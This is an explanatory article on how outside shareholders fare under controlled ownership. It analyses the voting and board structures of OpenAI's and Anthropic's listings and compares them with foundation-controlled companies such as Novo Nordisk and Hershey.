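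A time limit would be harder to reconcile with a nonprofit's purpose than with a founder's control. If OpenAI Group listed in 2027 with a seven-year limit, investors could take over its board in 2034, however capable its AI systems were by then. The worry about ageing founders and their heirs also applies less to the Foundation, because its directors can be replaced. But a nonprofit can also stray from its purpose, and a time limit would give shareholders a remedy that does not depend on an attorney general.

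The argument about informed buyers is much weaker for index funds. Jay Woods, a market strategist, told Reuters that under S&P's proposed changes, anyone with an S&P 500 fund in a retirement account would have become an "involuntary SpaceX shareholder". Savers can switch funds, but few would do so over one company. Savers who stay also gain if the company does well, so excluding it could cost them money.

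Investors who accept the Foundation's control can still object to the other exemptions. The Foundation may need to appoint the board to protect OpenAI's mission, but it does not need executives on the committee that sets their pay. An independent pay committee would protect public shareholders without reducing the Foundation's power over safety.

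## What did Anthropic's listing give its public shareholders?

Anthropic's public shareholders got an ordinary claim on any dividends and on the proceeds of a sale of the company, along with one vote per share. Those votes give them little power, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the directors and the seven co-founders hold a majority of the votes on almost everything else.

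### The trust behind the board

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started the company the next year. They needed investors' money to build large AI models but did not want investors to control the board, so Anthropic created the trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust is meant to help ensure that the company balances its goals responsibly as a public benefit corporation. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic and to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

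Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, including Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the arrangements the company announced in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so shareholders have no say in who joins or leaves. Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, chairs the trust today, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, has joined it.

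The trust is meant to have five members, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At one point after Bernanke's appointment it had only three: Shah, Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two of them could have chosen most of Anthropic's board at that point.

The trustees do not run the company. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson said they could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The directors they elect do have that power. To remove Dario Amodei as chief executive, the trustees would first replace any of their four directors who supported him, and the new board majority would then vote to dismiss him.

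The OpenAI Foundation has more formal powers than Anthropic's trust, including a veto over a sale of the company. When Anthropic announced the trust, it promised the trustees notice of actions that could significantly change the business, but did not mention a veto.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only two of them carry any economic rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
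|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share on general matters and on the directors the trust does not elect | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters and on the directors the trust does not elect | None |
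| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

If Anthropic pays a dividend, Class A and Class N shareholders receive the same amount per share, and the trust and Founder LLC receive nothing. The co-founders would still receive dividends on the Class A shares they own personally.

Founder LLC holds a single Class F share, whose votes grow with everyone else's. If Class A shareholders have 1,000 votes between them, Class F has 1,004. If Anthropic then issues another 1,000 Class A shares, Class F has 2,008. The founders therefore keep this voting power when the company raises money, however much their financial stake shrinks.

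Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon alone holds Class N shares equal to 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea, 2026). As Amazon and other partners sell, the number of voting shares rises, and each existing Class A share carries slightly less of the vote even though Anthropic has issued no new stock.

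We can estimate the public's voting power from the founders' holdings. Each founder owns roughly 240 million Class A shares, and together they own about 22% of the class, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*. This implies a total of about 7.6 billion Class A shares. The 980 million shares in the offering are about 13% of these, so their buyers have around 6% of the general vote. They own about 7% of the company's outstanding shares.

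Those two percentages are surprisingly close. Class F takes half of the vote, but business partners own a large part of the company without voting, which nearly makes up the difference. However, the public shareholders cannot win a vote even by combining their votes with other investors'.

### Counting the votes on a seven-seat board

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and no other shareholder votes on those seats. Class A and Class F shareholders together elect the other three.

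Suppose investors nominate rival candidates for all three seats, and every Class A shareholder except the founders votes for them. The rivals receive about 39% of the vote. The founders have about 61%, made up of 50.1% from Class F and the rest from their own Class A shares. Even if the founders voted their Class A shares for the rivals, the rivals would receive only 49.9%. Public shareholders therefore cannot elect any of the seven directors against the founders' wishes.

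The first confidential draft of the S-1 had no founder share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), in which a lawyer compares the seven drafts. Under that draft, Class A shareholders would apparently have elected the three directors whom the trust did not choose. Three directors cannot control a board of seven, but they can see confidential plans and question executives.

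Weinberg and Pau (August 2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Anthropic was preparing to give its founders extra votes, partly to insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic then added the Class F share before it sold any shares to the public. By contrast, the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried to increase their control seven years after the company listed and are now defending a lawsuit in Delaware.

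Once Anthropic's board approves a merger or charter amendment, the founders can normally supply the required majority of shareholders' votes alone. They can also defeat any shareholder proposal. In a rare exception, Delaware law gives Class A a separate vote on an amendment that would harm its rights. The founders own only 22% of that class, so the other holders could block the amendment.

Each of the seven co-founders in Founder LLC, including Dario Amodei, has one vote, and a majority decides how to cast the Class F votes on most matters. Four founders can therefore direct half of the general vote even if the other three disagree, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, who is also often called a co-founder, is not a member.

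If the members cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided enough members took part. If 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes. Class A shareholders therefore ordinarily decide only when the founders are deadlocked. With seven members, a tie would require an abstention or a departure, and the founders could still vote their own Class A shares as they liked.

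### How the structure can change

The founders' control has no expiry date. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus, if Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The founders' control can also end if Founder LLC is dissolved.

Five of the seven founders would therefore have to leave before the countdown starts, and their successors at the company would not automatically inherit their votes. Public shareholders would get a decisive vote at least 540 days, about a year and a half, after the fifth departure. Until then, power could become more concentrated. If only three founders remained and the ordinary majority rule still applied, two of them could direct half of the general vote.

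Once the Class F share is gone, the board divides into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, and shareholders elect one group a year. Public shareholders would then gain real votes, but each director would face election less often than before. Companies once widely used staggered terms like these to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually. Delaware law also lets shareholders remove directors on such a board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.

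The trust could also lose its control. Anthropic told investors that its rules for this are meant to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to The Standard. Even if the Class T stock passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would have to follow the company's rules on its public purpose.

The table shows who would elect the board in each case. The result for the case where only the trust's control has ended follows from Class F's general voting power, assuming the charter makes no other arrangement.

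| Special shares in existence | Who elects four directors | Who elects the other three | Who decides general votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class T and Class F, as now | The trust | The founders | The founders |
| Class T only | The trust | Class A shareholders | Class A shareholders |
| Class F only | The founders | The founders | The founders |
| Neither | Class A shareholders | Class A shareholders | Class A shareholders |

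Public shareholders would therefore gain nothing if the trust's control ended first. They could elect a majority of the board only after both classes no longer existed. Even then, they would need to win two annual elections, because the seven directors are elected in groups of two, two and three.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, thinks the S-1 gives the founders and employees enough votes to overrule the trust. If he is right, they could limit or end the power of the trust, which elects most of the board that supervises them.

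His reading is plausible because earlier versions of the structure had a similar override. When Anthropic created the trust, it described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The watchdog blog ailabwatch later obtained the charter and reported its voting thresholds for such changes in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The blogger found this slightly reassuring because the charter revealed nothing worse, but he kept all his earlier concerns about whether the trust had real power.

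The founders' majority and the employees' Class E votes could together be the new version of this override. But the S-1's cover describes Class E only as voting on "certain limited matters", which probably include changes to the trust, though this is not confirmed. Mowshowitz also based his reading on the October filing, which Anthropic amended three times before the listing. The final terms might require more votes than the founders and employees have, or cover only some of the trust's powers.

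An employee's number of Class E votes depends almost entirely on the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives the most influence to people who have promised away part of their wealth, so they would have less financial reason than other investors to end the trust's power. But they would still be voting on who supervises their company's leaders. At OpenAI in 2023, employees sided overwhelmingly with the chief executive against the board.

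The trust might be able to weaken the founders too. Each "continuing" founder has a vote in Founder LLC, which suggests that founders who leave the company lose theirs. If so, a board with a trust-appointed majority could dismiss enough founders to end Class F. But the countdown takes about 18 months, which would give the founders and employees plenty of time to use any override they have.

### How independent is the trust?

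Critics doubt that the trustees would ever confront Anthropic's leadership. The company's board chose the first trustees, and trustees then choose their successors. This process can keep the trustees independent, but it can equally keep them deferential. The possibility of being overridden gives them another reason to avoid a fight with the founders.

Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. When the trust had three trustees, its smallest known number, their backgrounds were in global health, economics and national security, and none specialized in keeping AI systems under human control. Such trustees may be good at judging whether executives are honest and competent, but less able to tell whether a new model is safe to release. They could still appoint directors who know about AI safety.

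Amazon, Google and Microsoft own non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they may also have influence over it because they supply the computing power it needs. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $121 billion with Google over the next decade. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in November 2023 either, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's decision. In 2024, Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* raised the worry that Anthropic's structure might not withstand pressure from its largest investors.

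Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, was more confident. During OpenAI's crisis, investors and clients asked him whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. Part of the argument was that Anthropic's directors have duties to shareholders as well as to the mission, while the directors who dismissed Sam Altman had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. A director who must consider both is less likely to accept the company's destruction for the sake of its mission.

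Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought stability was a central aim, but she also thought a crisis like OpenAI's was possible at Anthropic. When she said this, the trust elected one of five directors. It now elects four of seven.

Anthropic justifies giving the founders so many votes by pointing to their commitment, telling investors that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. It also notes that the plan spreads power among seven people, whereas SpaceX concentrates it in Elon Musk. The founders have worked together for years and may not restrain one another much, but at least four of them have to agree.

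The two bodies also cover different risks. While the founders remain, their votes protect the company from shareholders who might want to drop the mission. After they leave, the trust is supposed to do so. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will keep control until well after Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. If he is right, the trust would have to share power with them during the period that matters most for its purpose.

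### What Anthropic warned investors about

Anthropic told buyers that Class A shareholders could not determine the result of a general vote "regardless of how they vote". According to UA.News, it also warned that its structure could hinder an unwanted merger, an offer to buy shareholders' shares or an attempt to remove directors, and described the model as having no direct precedent among public companies.

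Anthropic also warned that its controllers may use their power to make decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests in the short, medium or long term, which could reduce the value of Class A shares. By including the long term, Anthropic reserved the right to make decisions that never pay off financially, whereas many companies say that caution costs money now and pays off later.

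The S-1 describes an actual conflict of this kind. In early 2026, the US Department of War suggested that it could use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private production, to make Anthropic drop its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic warned that such disputes could cost it revenue. Public shareholders who would prefer the revenue have no practical way to secure that outcome by voting.

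Mowshowitz still thinks the filing plays down both the danger of advanced AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He suspects the company wanted credit for its mission while sounding as normal as possible to investors. If Anthropic later gave up a very profitable model, shareholders might argue in a lawsuit that the filing had made such a sacrifice seem unlikely, although its explicit warnings would make that hard to prove.

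As a controlled company, Anthropic can also let Daniela Amodei, a member of Founder LLC, sit on the committee that nominates directors. The board's lead independent director is Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder. At the time of the filing, its safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. An independent nominating committee could not have overridden the trust or the founders, but it might have given them better candidates to choose from.

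### The offering and the lock-ups

The offering consisted of 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, worth $81.34 billion in total. The seven co-founders were the only existing shareholders who sold. Together they sold about 23.65 million shares, worth about $280 million per founder, and kept almost all of their holdings. Anthropic also gave the banks that ran the offering a 30-day option to buy another 147 million shares at $83.

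Less than 20% of the shares went to individual investors. The first trade on 19 November was at $111.50, which made the 980 million shares worth almost $28 billion more than their first buyers had paid. The Tech Portal reported that the price then fell part of the way back.

Seven companies separately agreed to buy 313.25 million Class N shares for $26 billion, also at $83 each. Google and the chipmaker Nvidia each committed about $10 billion, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC committed the rest. Lock-up agreements do not cover these shares, though securities law restricts their resale.

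Those who bought at $83 paid mostly for future growth, since less than $10 of net tangible assets backed each share after the offering. They can also expect dilution, because Anthropic had 13.22 billion shares outstanding but would have about 18.14 billion if it issued all the shares it had promised to employees and others. The larger count is why press reports valued the company at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, while the outstanding shares alone were worth $1.1 trillion.

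Existing shareholders can sell their shares in stages rather than all at once. The totals below count Class A and Class N shares together.

| Earliest date | Shares released |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, from employees, former employees, consultants and non-founder directors and officers |
| 15 December 2026 and 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million on each date |
| 19 January and 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million on each date |
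| After the annual results for 2026 | Up to 1.7 billion |
| After the results for the first quarter of 2027, or by 17 May 2027 | Up to 3 billion |
| After the results for the third quarter of 2027, or by 18 November 2027 | The last shares, including most of the co-founders' |

Smaller releases fall between some of these dates. By 2 February 2027, shareholders will be able to sell about 1.6 billion shares, two-thirds more than the whole offering. Not all of them will want to, but the early trading price was set while most of the company's shares could not yet be sold.

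Releasing shares in stages spreads out the selling, so public shareholders are less likely to face one sudden fall in the share price. They also see financial results before most of the largest releases. The schedule also favours employees, some of whom could sell on the first day at the highest early prices.

### Did investors put a price on weak votes?

Strong demand for the shares shows that people wanted to buy Anthropic on these terms. They may still have paid less because of their weak votes, but nobody knows what they would have paid for the same business with ordinary voting rights.

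Suppose investors thought a share with full votes was worth $120 and valued the shares on offer at 10% less because of the founders and the trust. They would still value those shares at $108 each, so an offering at $83 would attract orders for many more shares than were available. Demand would not reveal the discount, even though the discount reduced the value of the outstanding shares by about $160 billion.

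Investors also had strong reasons to buy that were unrelated to voting rights. Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The offering covered only about 7% of the outstanding shares, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could raise the valuation of the whole company.

The Class N sale looks like a better test of what a vote is worth. Class N has the same economic rights as Class A but no votes, and seven large companies paid $83 a share for it, the same price the public paid for a share with a vote. On a simple reading, a vote is worth nothing.

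But this comparison measures only the value of a Class A vote that cannot defeat the founders, not what shareholders would pay to take control from the founders and the trust. The buyers also knew that the next owner would usually get a voting share. Several of them sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, so they had other reasons to invest. Google bought through an option that fixed its price at the offer price. Class N does not trade on an exchange, where a gap between the two prices might appear.

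Some analysts did expect the control structure to affect the valuation. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, gave Anthropic 8 points for governance but thought the filing could move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on the scorecard. One open question was whether the Amodeis would get founder control. The lawyer who compared the drafts also expected the price to reflect the founders' votes and called this "the bargain".

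Some investors may have paid more for the shares because of Anthropic's governance structure, if they trusted the founders' judgement or thought a reputation for caution would win customers. Prices from the offering and the first day's trading don't show how much the structure raised or lowered what investors paid.

### How Anthropic differs from OpenAI

Public shareholders cannot control the board at either company, but the two companies divide power differently. The OpenAI column is based on the October 2025 terms, a Foundation stake of about 22%, and the assumption that each ordinary share carries one vote on general matters.

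| | OpenAI Group | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the board | The Foundation elects every director | The trust elects four of seven, and the founders can decide the other three |
| The controller's equity | About 22%, plus a warrant | The trust has none. The founders own roughly 13% of outstanding shares |
| Who can pass a general vote alone | Nobody | The founders |
| Can other shareholders remove a director? | Yes, by two-thirds, but the Foundation picks the replacement | Not against the wishes of the trust or the founders |
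| State supervision of the controller | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | None |

If OpenAI lists shares with full votes, its other shareholders may therefore have more power over ordinary decisions than Anthropic's do. The Foundation can veto a sale of OpenAI but needs other investors to approve one, while Anthropic's founders need only the board's approval. But the trust and the founders each elect some of Anthropic's directors, so a disagreement between them would show up inside the board, whereas at OpenAI one nonprofit chooses all the directors.

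Unlike the Foundation, Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the share price, but the founders do. Each founder owned about $20 billion of shares at the offer price. They would share in any loss they imposed on public shareholders, though their pledge to give away 80% reduces their personal loss.

Anthropic has no state supervisor, so its public shareholders do not have to worry that an attorney general will use the trust's charitable purpose to demand a costly change, as one could at OpenAI. But this also leaves the mission with less protection. When OpenAI planned in 2024 to end its nonprofit's control, two attorneys general helped preserve it. If Anthropic's founders and enough other shareholders decided to end the trust's control, no public official would have a similar right to intervene on the trust's behalf.

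Some shareholders may have that right instead. According to the 2023 account on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, Anthropic and groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough could enforce the trust's terms. An individual who bought a few shares in the listing is unlikely to qualify. A large investor might, but would have to care enough about the trust's purpose to spend money defending it, perhaps at the expense of its own returns.

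## How have foundation-controlled listed companies treated outside shareholders?

Foundation-controlled companies have on average been about as profitable as other companies, but their outside shareholders have rarely had much influence over who runs the business or whether it is sold. Most of the evidence comes from Denmark, where a nonprofit that controls an ordinary business is called an industrial foundation. According to Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations. The foundations' boards choose their own members, whose pay does not depend on the company's profits.

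Two of the best-known companies with this kind of owner are Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, and Hershey, the American chocolate maker.

### How Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation funds scientific and humanitarian work and has a duty to give its companies a stable basis for their business and research. It controls Novo Nordisk through Novo Holdings, an investment company it owns. Novo Holdings owns all of Novo Nordisk's A shares, which have 100 votes each. The B shares, which the public can buy, have 10 votes each. Novo Holdings puts its total holding at 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes. The foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares, according to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*, so nobody can buy control.

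Outside shareholders own about 72% of Novo Nordisk but have about 23% of the votes. Unlike OpenAI Group's outside shareholders, they can vote on directors, but the foundation would outvote them even if they all voted together.

Novo Nordisk's outside shareholders have more power over its articles of association, the Danish equivalent of a charter. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the share capital represented at the meeting, according to the company's *Corporate governance*. The foundation has enough votes but holds far too little of the capital to pass an amendment alone. If every share were represented, the owners of about 46% of the outside shares could block an amendment.

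By 2025 Novo Nordisk had lost its lead in obesity drugs to the American company Eli Lilly. That May the foundation removed the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, according to BioSpace's *Novo Holdings' Assets Fell 34% in 2025 As Its Namesake Drugmaker Struggled* (2026). Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chairs the foundation and ran Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016, joined the company's board as an observer.

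The foundation then asked for a much bigger change to the board than the directors wanted. The directors proposed adding a few people with new skills and keeping most existing members. On 21 October they gave way and called a special shareholders' meeting. In a statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), they said they had considered the foundation's majority of the votes. Refusing would only have delayed a vote they were certain to lose.

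At the meeting on 14 November, the chair, the vice chair and five other directors stepped down. Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair and three other new directors. The resulting board had nine members (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Employees had elected four of them and shareholders five, including Sørensen and Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings.

Some large investors objected. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, abstained. The Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS voted against the new directors, and ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended abstaining, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* (2025). The Norwegian fund abstained on Sørensen again in March 2026, citing concerns about shareholder protection, according to Chopping's *Norwegens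 Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman* (2026). The fund owned 1.6% of Novo Nordisk's shares, which carry only about 0.5% of the votes.

These objections may still have had some effect. Sørensen promised to look after the interests of "all shareholders" and to talk to the minority. He told investors he would stay for two to three years and that the foundation did not want to govern the company this way in future, according to BioSpace's *Novo foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*. In February 2026 the company nominated two experienced drug executives, Jan van de Winkel and Ramona Sequeira, to the board. But minority shareholders could not hold Sørensen to any of his promises.

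Novo Nordisk's problems continued after the change. By February its shares had fallen 49% in a year, according to insider.gr's *Η Νovo Nordisk ενισχύει το Δ.Σ της με δυο βετεράνους της φαρμακοβιομηχανίας*, and the company expected its sales to fall by 5% in 2026. Much of this had causes that no board could quickly remove, such as lower US drug prices and cheap copies of its weight-loss drugs.

The foundation shared in the loss, as Novo Holdings' assets fell from €142 billion to €93 billion during 2025, mainly because Novo Nordisk's share price dropped. The foundation therefore had a strong financial reason to act, and it acted faster than dissatisfied investors usually can at a company with no controlling owner. But Sørensen complained that the old board had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market. The foundation had controlled the election of that board, and Kutay sat on it.

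Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg, said she would never do what Sørensen had done, according to Kongskov (2026), in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*. She saw the dispute as confirmation that her own foundation should go in the opposite direction. A foundation can evidently have the same legal power as Novo's and use it very differently, so an investor cannot tell from the share terms alone how much interference to expect.

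### The sale that Hershey's trust cancelled

Hershey's founder, Milton Hershey, left his controlling shares to a trust that supports a boarding school for poor children. In 2002 the trust had 31% of the common stock and 77% of the votes (Associated Press, *State goes to court over possible Hershey Foods sale*). The trust's duty is to the school, not to Hershey's other shareholders (Fortune, 2016).

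In July 2002 The Wall Street Journal reported that the trustees planned to sell Hershey. They worried that the school depended too heavily on one company's shares. Hershey's chief executive disagreed with the plan, but the trust had enough votes to insist on it.

Local people feared for their jobs and started a campaign called "Derail the Sale". Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, supervised the trust as a charity and was also running for governor. His office had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify, but he now asked a court to block a sale. He conceded that diversifying was desirable but argued that it was not urgent and that a buyer would probably cut jobs. The trustees answered that the trust existed for the school and had no duty to support the local economy. On 4 September the judge temporarily blocked any sale.

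By mid-September the trustees had two offers. Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, offered $12.5 billion, or $89 a share. That was 42% above Hershey's share price before the plan to sell became public, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*. Nestlé and Cadbury together offered about $75 a share. After a ten-hour meeting on 17 September, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject both offers.

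| News in 2002 | Share price before | Share price after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sale plan becomes public (25 July) | $62.50 | $78.30 | +25% |
| Local opposition grows (29 July to 5 August) | $79.49 | $72.37 | -9% |
| The judge blocks a sale (4 September) | $75.60 | $72.51 | -4% |
| The trustees abandon the sale (18 September) | $73.81 | $65.00 | -12% |

An investor who held Hershey shares throughout ended up slightly better off, but lost the chance to sell at $89. Outside shareholders owned 69% of the company but had no vote on starting or cancelling the sale. The court case was not about their rights. The Middle Market notes that it was fought under Pennsylvania's law on trusts and charities, and that the attorney general's main target was the trust, not the company's board.

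Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used the episode to measure what the trust's control cost. They estimated how Hershey's shares normally moved with the American stock market, using the 100 trading days before the news, then subtracted the expected movement on 25 July from the actual one. The difference was 25.5%, which they valued at $2.7 billion for all shareholders, including about $850 million for the trust.

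The dollar figures are probably too high because Klick and Sitkoff multiplied 25.5% by Hershey's market value after the share price had jumped. The same percentage of its value the day before the jump is about $2.2 billion.

Because the study covers one company on a few days, its results could also be due to chance. To check this, the study compared those days with Hershey's price movements on 600 randomly chosen days in the surrounding years. Movements as large as those on 25 July and 18 September were extremely rare, so the news almost certainly caused them. The fall on the day of the court order was less unusual and could have been chance.

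The reason the shares rose is less clear. Klick and Sitkoff conclude that the trustees had failed to make Hershey's managers run the company as profitably as they could. But buyers usually pay a premium even for well-run companies. They may expect savings from combining the two businesses, or they may overpay. If Hershey's buyer would have overpaid, cancelling the sale saved the buyer's shareholders some of the money that Hershey's shareholders lost. The study is therefore good evidence that the trust's decision was expensive for outside shareholders, but weaker evidence that Hershey was badly managed.

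Pennsylvania then made a future sale harder. Since November 2002, a charitable trust that received control of a listed company from its founder has had to notify the attorney general and the company's employees in the state before selling that control. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must show by clear and convincing evidence that the sale is necessary. Ten trustees left the board, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Fisher ran advertisements saying he had saved more than 6,000 jobs, but he lost the election, and Hershey announced layoffs in 2007.

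### Mondelez tries twice

In June 2016 Mondelez, the maker of Oreo cookies, offered $107 a share for Hershey, or about $23 billion. The offer was 10% above the market price, according to Egan's *Hershey Stock Crashes After Chocolate Merger Talks Fall Through*. Mondelez also offered to protect jobs, keep the combined company in the town of Hershey and take the Hershey name. Hershey replied that the offer gave it "no basis for further discussion", according to Canadian Grocer's *Mondelez ends talks to buy Hershey* (2016), but the two companies kept talking.

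The trust was then in a separate dispute with Pennsylvania's attorney general over how it was run. In July the trust agreed that five of its board members would leave by the end of 2017. Hershey did not want to consider a deal until the trust had its new board, according to a person quoted by ESM Magazine. Mondelez gave up on 29 August, and Hershey's shares fell 11% that evening. The attorney general had not opposed this bid, but the dispute with the trust made a deal harder for shareholders to get.

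Mondelez tried again to buy Hershey in 2024. That December the trust, which had roughly 80% of the votes, rejected its preliminary offer as too low, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Hershey's Main Owner Rejects Mondelez's Offer as Too Low* (2024). Convenience Store News' *Hershey Rejects Mondelēz's Preliminary Takeover Bid* notes that the trust had been slowly selling some of its Hershey shares to diversify.

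Outside shareholders can still do well after a bid is rejected. Hershey's shares later traded well above the $107 Mondelez offered in 2016, so those who kept their shares could eventually sell for more. The trust also has a reason to hold out for a good price, since a higher price means more money for the school. But outside shareholders never got to vote on the Mondelez bid, which would have been attractive to many of them, and they had no way to make the trust explain its decision.

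### How Danish foundation-owned companies perform

Economic theory suggests that foundation-controlled companies should do badly. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* (2023) gives two main reasons. A foundation's directors gain little from higher profits, so they may supervise managers less closely. The company may also grow more slowly if it cannot raise money by selling shares. But a patient owner can help a company whose research or factories take many years to pay off.

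Steen Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, has tested these ideas for three decades. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) used the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 to compare foundation-owned companies with those that had personal owners and those with many small shareholders. To his surprise, the foundation-owned companies did slightly better. Other studies of growth, market value and share returns have generally found foundation-owned companies to be no worse than others, or slightly better.

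Foundation ownership seems to affect how companies behave more than how much they earn. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen and Poulsen, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often, borrow less, survive longer, and score higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* reports a claim by Thomsen's research group that industrial foundations last five times as long as other types of companies.

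The main doubt about all these results is that founders usually give foundations businesses that have already succeeded. A company that has survived its first 30 years is likely to survive longer than a new one, whoever owns it. Studies can compare companies of similar age and size, but they cannot easily measure whatever made a founder confident that the business would last.

Survival is also a poor measure of how a company treats its shareholders. If Wrigley had bought Hershey in 2002, Hershey's shareholders would have received a 42% premium, but the sale would count as a failure in a study of survival because Hershey would no longer have been independent.

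Low borrowing has a similar problem. It makes bankruptcy less likely, which is good for employees and for a foundation with most of its wealth in one company. Public shareholders usually own shares in many companies, so they can let each one take more risk in exchange for a higher expected return.

The definition of foundation ownership also varies between studies. A study by Thomsen and David Schroeder, described in Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2022), includes companies whose largest owner is a foundation with as little as 10% of the votes. Other shareholders could easily outvote such a foundation, so the results may not apply to a company like Novo Nordisk.

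### Does the value of unequal votes fade with age?

A larger body of American research covers companies whose shares carry unequal votes, most of them controlled by founders or families. Michaely counted 900 such companies in the United States between 1971 and 2015.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) summarises a study of American companies that listed between 1980 and 2015. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste matched each company whose shares carried unequal votes with a similar one whose shares carried equal votes. At the end of the year they listed, the companies with unequal votes were worth 11% more on average. The difference then shrank and disappeared after about six years, according to Mendoza College of Business.

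Investors who buy at the listing may therefore pay a premium that does not last. Suppose two companies are alike except that one has unequal votes and is worth $111 billion, while the other is worth $100 billion. If the premium disappears over six years and the companies otherwise grow equally fast, an investment in the first ends up worth about 10% less than the same amount invested in the second, a shortfall of 1.7% a year.

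The published version of *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024), which covers 1980 to 2019, suggests that dual-class firms' early valuation premium may come from founders with unusual vision and leadership skills. The premium may fade because founders gradually sell shares while keeping their votes, so they have less to lose from bad decisions.

Neither explanation is certain. Founders can most easily demand extra votes when investors are already keen to buy, so companies with unequal votes may have been more promising from the start. Their advantage might have faded under equal votes too, as competitors caught up. The study shows how the value of these companies typically changes, but not what would happen to a particular company if it changed its voting rules.

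### Patient owners and sheltered managers

Supporters of foundation control argue that it helps every shareholder, because managers can invest for the long term without worrying about the next quarter's results or a hostile bid. The Danish evidence fits this fairly well, because foundation-owned companies there don't earn clearly less than others. They should if freedom from outside pressure usually made managers lazy.

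Critics argue that the same freedom protects poor managers. Their best evidence is the jump in Hershey's share price when investors thought the trust was about to sell. Klick and Sitkoff also describe how, after the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor rationed the company's products and stored a huge reserve of cocoa beans instead of building more factories, because he was afraid of putting the school's income at risk. Outside shareholders bore most of the cost of this caution, which Klick and Sitkoff think is partly why Hershey never became as international as Mars, Nestlé or Cadbury.

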